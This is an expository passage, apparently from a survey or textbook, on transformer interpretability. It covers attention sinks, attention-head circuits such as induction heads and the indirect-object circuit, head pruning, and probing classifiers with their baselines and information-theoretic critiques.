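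Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks force a model to form an attention sink. In one such task, the model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it put weight on ordinary tokens at the other positions, their values would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. The first token is not part of the average, so its value can be zero. As the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

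The same task needs no sink if the weights don't have to add up to 1. When Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with a function that scores each token independently, they also found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). A smaller change is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. If three tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a third of the weight, but the changed version gives them a total weight of only 0.02. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

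The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later position can read from it and attention never mixes other tokens into it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how the sink forms. A few early MLP layers make some entries of the token's residual stream extremely large, and these entries persist because later layers only add to the stream. Normalisation then makes the other entries very small, which leaves nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key, whatever the prompt. Heads whose queries align with that key give it a high score.

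A token's meaning has little effect on whether it becomes an attention sink. With random tokens as input, Gu and colleagues still found sinks in 91% of the heads of Llama 3 8B. When they repeated a single token throughout the input, the sinks disappeared because every position then had the same vector.

Sinks may also help the network by limiting how much information spreads between positions. Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, and the change affected the other positions much more when the prompt had no beginning marker.

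*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports the same concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention, so softmax can't be the whole explanation. The weights for this model come from rewriting its computation in the form of attention. Ran-Milo had cited Mamba models as an example without sinks, but the proof is still valid because it shows only that softmax is enough to force a sink in certain tasks.

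Some attention sinks are active. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. The two kinds look alike on a map of the attention weights. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting them to zero had little effect. The second kind had value vectors of normal length and added much the same vector to every position, and setting those values to zero had a large effect.

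Removing the attention to a sink of the first kind disrupted the network, even though the sink's value contributed almost nothing. This can happen because the weight moves to other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on a sink with a value of zero and 0.1 on a word with a value of length 4, so its output has length 0.4. If an experimenter erases the sink and rescales the remaining weight to 1, the output grows to length 4. A test like Serrano and Smith's would rate the sink as very important, although it supplied no information.

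### What a weight map can establish

A small attention weight is usually better evidence of how much a position contributes to a head's output than a large one. If a head puts a weight of 0.001 on a position, it takes almost nothing directly from it unless the value vector is enormous. In BERT, the lengths of the vectors that a head weights typically differ from that head's average by only about 22%. A large weight on an ordinary word therefore usually means a sizeable contribution, but a large weight on a special token or punctuation mark may mean almost none.

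Even when a position makes a large contribution, the information may not come from the word at that position. From the second layer onwards, the vector at each position may also contain information that earlier heads brought in from other positions. The network may therefore still be using the word "Colosseum" when a late layer gives it a small weight, since an earlier head may have copied its information to a position with a larger weight.

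An attention head's weight map can show which positions the head reads from. Maps from many sentences can also show that the head reliably follows a relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. But the weights alone can't show what information the head copies or whether the prediction depends on that information. To find out, researchers have to examine the head's value vectors and change what the head does.

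## Tracing the job of individual attention heads

If Q, K and V are the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, and W is its output matrix, we can write the head's work as

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) (WV) xⱼ

where xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. The four matrices only matter in pairs. QᵀK, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. WV, the OV circuit (for output and value), determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues introduced this split in their 2021 framework and used it to read small transformers without MLP layers directly from their weights.

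The split between QK and OV circuits explains some strange mistakes. One head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes it attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", not the word the head is attending from, so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" each time. The model therefore also gives too much probability to "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

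Heads in successive layers can combine because later heads read from the residual stream, which contains the output of earlier heads. An earlier head can change where a later head attends by altering its queries or keys, and what it copies by altering its values.

### Induction heads

The best-known combination completes a repeated sequence, "A B ... A", with "B". Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again:

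1. At "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the token before this was Aunt" to the stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches keys containing this information, so it attends to "Sally".
3. The later head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next word.

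The later head is called an induction head. It needs the earlier head because the key at "Sally" has to contain information from another position, so ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in normal text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed during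 the same period, and the models began to make the mistakes one would expect from such heads. For example, in the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which gives a single layer the information it normally lacks. One-layer models then learned to use context too, and deeper models learned it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their large models and called their evidence there correlational. As a rival explanation, they suggested that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would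 make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then substituted this average for the head's output on prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it helped the model give the right answer.

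The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some heads that represent tasks, which can make induction look more important than it is.

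To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top heads of one type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced task accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, whereas ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with model size. The earlier finding therefore holds for predicting later tokens in ordinary text, but not for learning a task from examples.

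Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, which they did not do.

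### A circuit for choosing between two names

Most behaviours need more than two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

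They traced the circuit backwards from the logits with a method called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything that reads it. Path patching replaces it only along chosen routes, for example from one head directly to the logits, or from one head to the queries of another. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so patching an important route should reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on back to the early layers. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

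| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | word after first "John" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | second "John" | word after first "John" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | last word | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
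| Name movers | last word | "Mary" | raise "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | last word | "Mary" | lower "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | last word | varies | replace the name movers if they fail |

Each label needed its own test. To check whether the three name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through the heads' OV circuits. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

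In this circuit, the induction heads unexpectedly pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, rather than promoting the word that followed it. When the researchers altered the position signal from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall.

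The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, although ablating every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task.

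### Three scores for one circuit

With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure of its faithfulness. But a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers came even closer to the full model, so faithfulness alone was not enough evidence that those heads belonged in the explanation.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which is stricter than the measure of the same name that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. It removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the logit differences F that remain:

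incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same set of heads from both should leave their logit differences close together, whichever heads are removed. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. With those heads removed, the circuit no longer predicts what the model does. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

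The third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to be needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. With those other heads removed, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so every head contributed, though some contributed very little.

### Heads that compensate for each other

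Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads then performed the same function.

The team suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, had taught the model to cope with such losses, but they did not test this. Similar compensation, often called self-repair, occurs in larger models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to stop it from completing a repeated name. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, which prevented those heads from starting to attend to the name instead.

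Ablation results also depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices of method, including what to replace an activation with and whether to replace a head's whole output or only particular connections. No two of the seven well-known studies it compares made the same choices.

The indirect-object circuit is a set of connections between heads, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads. This is a lenient test, because the remaining heads can still pass information through connections outside the circuit. The result also depends on the values that replace the ablated heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences of the same form with three different names, which remove the information about which name is repeated but keep the information that a name comes next. So the circuit explains how the model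 chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Averages over the original sentences would also have kept the information that one name is repeated, leaving the circuit less to explain. Scores from studies that used different ablations therefore aren't directly comparable.

### How many heads a network needs

If heads can replace each other, a network may have more of them than it needs. Two studies from 2019 tested this on transformers built for translation, in which an encoder reads the original sentence and a decoder writes its translation. Both measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the output matches human translations.

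In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied a model that translates English into Russian. They multiplied the output of each of the encoder's 48 heads by a gate, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They could remove 38 heads with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

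The last heads to be removed mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object. In one model, a head attended from verbs to their objects with 78% accuracy, compared with 41% for always choosing the word at the most common distance from the verb. Another type of head attended to the rarest word in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified.

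*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In 15 of a translation model's 18 attention layers, this lowered the BLEU score by less than 1 point. In the last layer where the decoder attends to the encoder's output, it lowered the score by 18.89 points, enough to ruin the translations. In BERT, reducing any single layer to one head changed accuracy by less than 1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

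These results show that a smaller network can do the task, but they don't show that the original network doesn't use its other heads. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the lost functions, but the remaining encoder heads could still adapt as training continued. When only one layer is reduced at a time, all the other layers can compensate. Still, there is some theoretical reason to expect spare heads. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that about one head per hidden feature is enough, and that the rest can be removed without much loss.

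### Explaining attention scores by features

Path patching shows which heads matter, but not what in the text made a head attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues answer this by splitting the attention score itself. Sparse autoencoders describe the stream at each position as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ QᵀK dⱼ) + remainder

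Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position the head attends from, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position it might attend to, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. The remainder covers constants and anything the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The formula leaves out the division by √d. Suppose the current position has the feature "this word is Aunt" at strength 2, an earlier position has "the word before this was Aunt" at strength 1.5, and the QK circuit gives the pair a value of 0.8. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score.

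In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that completed "Aunt" with "Sally" did more than match a repeated word. Some pairs of features made them attend to names in general, and others to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" for these heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other common names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. They found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the right colour and compare it with the stated one, but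 found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without the model first calculating the answer.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses a related method to turn such pairs into written rules. In each rule, a feature at an earlier position and another at the current position together make an output feature more or less likely.

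Feature pairs explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a position can get a large weight just because the others score lower, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Reconstruction errors can also hide an important step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but these errors kept them from seeing in detail how the model had identified that option as correct.

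### One head, several jobs

A head's role in one task may reveal little about what it does elsewhere, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small suggest. Lieberum and colleagues found this problem in a larger model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which examined how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found evidence that the heads that select the right letter represent an option's place in the list, but this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random labels replaced the usual letters.

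Larger models can also use far more heads for a task. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that state whether A and B are true and then ask about a combination of them. It sorts heads into three roles, splitting, transmission and fact retrieval. All three roles appeared in each of four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 323 of the 1,024 heads had one of these roles with one ordering of the prompt, and 377 did with another.

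*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that displays a head's behaviour across a large dataset, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found a head that helps the model track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The tool showed that, on ordinary text, this head also links the parts of long words split into several tokens, and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". These three behaviours covered most of the examples, and the head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each. The description "years from 1000 to 1999" was slightly too broad, because when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

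One attention head is known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating examples were multiple-choice questions. Its other uses looked related, because in each the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

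The researchers only partly understood another head, which mostly attends between place names. It seemed to attend to the place that didn't belong with the others, so they wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. The head's weights were consistent with this. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 a right angle). For cities in other countries, the average was 0.01.

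On real text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the odd-one-out account. But nobody could have guessed this from the words alone, and many other examples did not clearly fit the account.

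Such heads are harder to split into simpler units than neurons are. A neuron adds a single fixed direction to the stream, so if it has unrelated meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can add many directions, so it can do several jobs without later layers confusing them. Existing methods describe the output of attention layers as a sum of single directions, so they split a single job, such as copying any word, into many separate features. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

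## Probing classifiers and what their accuracy measures

Instead of picking a neuron or an attention head and asking what it does, researchers can pick a property, such as a word's part of speech, and ask whether anything in the network's activations predicts it. They don't need to know in advance which parts of the network carry the information. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on texts that have labels for the property, and save the activations at a chosen layer and text position.
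2. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

The most common kind is the linear probe:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, each row of W is a learned direction for one label, and b holds a constant for each label. With (1, 0) as the row for "noun", (0, 1) as the row for "verb" and b set to zero, an h of (2, 1) scores 2 for "noun" and 1 for "verb", so the probe gives "noun" a probability of 73%.

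Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea of probing to 2015 studies of word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They placed probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of each image. The error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. But in a small network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% before the network was trained, just from passing the images through layers of random weights. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network learned the property it predicts.

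### Grammar in the layers of BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to find where different kinds of linguistic information become available in a 24-layer version of BERT. They trained one probe on the word vectors that enter the network (layer 0), another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. If Δ(l) is the improvement from adding layer l, then

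expected layer = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

where both sums start at layer 1. If the score rises by 6 points with layer 1, 3 with layer 2 and 1 with layer 3, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3)/10, or 1.5.

Probes identified parts of speech in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in much the same order. The order in the network holds only on average. For the sentence "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked".

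In many cases, identifying a word's part of speech hardly required the network. A probe on layer 0, where the vectors contain no information about the surrounding words, already got 89% right.

### The structural probe

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the cats barks", "dog" is one step from "barks" in the tree, while "cats" is three steps away, through "near" and "dog", although it stands right beside the verb. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a single matrix B can turn these tree distances into geometric ones:

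distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activation vectors of two words. Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of steps between the words, for all pairs of words in each sentence. Squared distances suit trees because steps at right angles to each other add up exactly. Three words in a chain could lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives squared distances of 1 for each step and 2 from end to end.

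Hewitt and Manning then built a tree from the predicted distances and measured the percentage of links that were correct. The best layer of BERT scored 82.5%, and the first layer of ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, scored 77.0%. Replacing ELMo's trained layer with a random one lowered the score to 59.8%, and linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. The matrix B needed at most 64 to 128 dimensions, although the vectors have 1,024.

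A deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge. But the structural probe tests the more specific claim that one fixed linear map recovers the distance between every pair of words.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The random layer's score of 59.8% shows how much a probe can achieve without any learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution more directly. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its activations and memorising the tag. They defined

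selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and obtained these results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of tags. In a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 97% on a real task and 92% on random labels gives weaker evidence about the network than one that scores 95% and 70%, because the first could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words.

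Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, less than on the first layer and barely more than the 96.3% on an untrained layer. Yet its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on information the network has computed about the word's role.

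A more selective probe isn't always better. The probes with hidden layers were the most accurate at finding the word that each word depends on, even though one of them did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Some of the information about syntax may be in a form that the simpler probes can't extract.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its probe, which presents the task to the model as a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective. However, the study's other tests suggested that the probe learned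 little by itself. The activations contain the word's identity, which is half of what the control task needs.

### Measuring the effort

A probe that can learn both real and random labels may still need much more data or many more weights to learn the random ones. Voita and Titov (2020) measured this effort in bits in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in the shortest possible message. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

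At first they have no trained probe, so Alice sends a small batch of labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue:

codelength = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

Here t is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier batches. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds and the first batch contains 100, which take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on those gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time, the other 900 take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If another probe gives it only 0.6, they take 663 bits, for a total of 763. The second probe might become just as accurate with more data, but its codelength is longer because it learned more slowly.

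In ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Codelength, where shorter is better, gave the opposite ranking, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In layer 1, the codelengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe designs, layer 0 accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, while the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

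Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. Training with this code removes unnecessary units from the probe. In probes trained on layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On another set of part-of-speech labels, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a randomly initialized one, but the code was about 50% longer for the random layer.

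### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues asked what a probe could tell us about a network if it were perfect. They define the information that a representation R carries about a property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A network computes R from the sentence S, and processing can lose information but never add any, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, which means that someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the vectors. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

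To measure how much information a representation contains, we should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, because a weaker one only underestimates the amount. But then we learn about the language and nothing about the network. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define and measure that instead.

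In their experiments, they trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText word vectors, which ignore context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. BERT's vectors also reveal which word is present, so with perfect probes BERT could never do worse than fastText. The probes must therefore have failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors.

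Alain and Bengio had anticipated the objection with a picture of a lion and the same picture printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would warn a person in time. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same point about an encrypted document, and conclude that probes should measure usable information:

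usable information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in a chosen family V can reach, such as the linear probes. Unlike ordinary information, this can increase as a network processes a text. It also makes the choice of probe an explicit assumption about how the network arranges the information. Linear probes are a reasonable first choice because neurons and attention heads also start by taking dot products with the residual stream, although several layers together can extract much more than a linear probe can.

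Hewitt and colleagues also corrected a bias in comparisons with word vectors. If a layer recorded only the parts of speech that the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb, it would score worse than plain word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. In conditional probing, the probe therefore gets the word vectors as well:

gain = performance(word vectors and layer) − performance(word vectors alone)

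The usual comparison suggests that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades.

### How few neurons are enough

The probes described so far use every entry of an activation vector. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited each probe to at most k neurons and looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. A probe that succeeds with k = 1 identifies a single neuron that predicts the feature. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore started with the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, they used an algorithm that finds the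 provably best set among these. For larger k, they repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

One neuron was often enough to detect a general property of a text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Ablating a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to represent a feature, but the number changed little for parts of speech, and a large model may replace one neuron for capital letters with several for specific uses such as abbreviations and shouting.

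Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that, on the probing data, looked like almost perfect detectors of two-word phrases such as "social security". On a wider range of text, these neurons also activated for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else, and Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition in a real language model. But they judged the neurons mainly by their inputs, which may overstate how polysemantic the neurons are.

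A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even when the model doesn't represent it in superposition. For example, a probe for athletes may need several because the model has one neuron for each sport. Researchers can distinguish this case from superposition by checking whether the neurons activate together, since in this case a footballer should activate only the football neuron.

The choice of negative examples also determines what a probe finds. A neuron that responds to people in general will do well if the dataset contrasts politicians with random words, while a neuron that responds to anything political will do well if it contrasts politicians with other people. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random words that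 they barely affected the score.

### Baselines, layers and positions in current work

Many recent studies probe for properties of a whole text, such as whether a statement is true. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words, and researchers often shuffle the labels among the examples instead. Shuffling lowered accuracy on a three-way task in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) from between 69% and 91% to about 33%, which is chance. But any probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new examples, however good it is at memorising, because the labels follow no rule, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which stay the same for each word.

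A probe's accuracy is more informative when compared with how well other information predicts the same labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a model with 70 billion parameters would give a certain kind of derailed response, with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87. The same kind of probe predicted the larger model's derailments with an accuracy of 0.72 when trained on a model with one billion parameters that never gave such responses. This was possible because ambiguous prompts were more likely to cause derailment and both models represent ambiguity. Only the difference in accuracy could be specific to the larger model, and part of that may arise because it represents the prompts in more detail. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends also comparing a probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

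Probes can also use text position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the study shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The average difference was 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

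Probes usually work best on a layer between the first and the last. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the best layer for probing truth was 64% to 80% of the way through each of seven Qwen2.5 models. Replacing the linear probe with one that had a hidden layer made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

The last token is a common position to probe because it can draw on all the earlier text. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), probes identified the task a text belonged to with 82% to 90% accuracy at the last token, but only 47% to 57% at the thirtieth token from the end. A probe can instead learn how much weight to give each of the last few positions. In the Qwen2.5 models, this worked better than probing only the last token when there were 10,000 labels, but the last token was best when there were 100, presumably because that is too few to learn good weights.

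A direction learned at one position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that directions learned at the last token did worse when they were applied to every token and the highest score was used. Directions learned at nearby positions can be more alike. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The best token to probe differed between Gemma and Qwen, but in the middle and later layers, training probes at different positions gave nearly the same direction.

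## Testing whether a network uses what a probe finds

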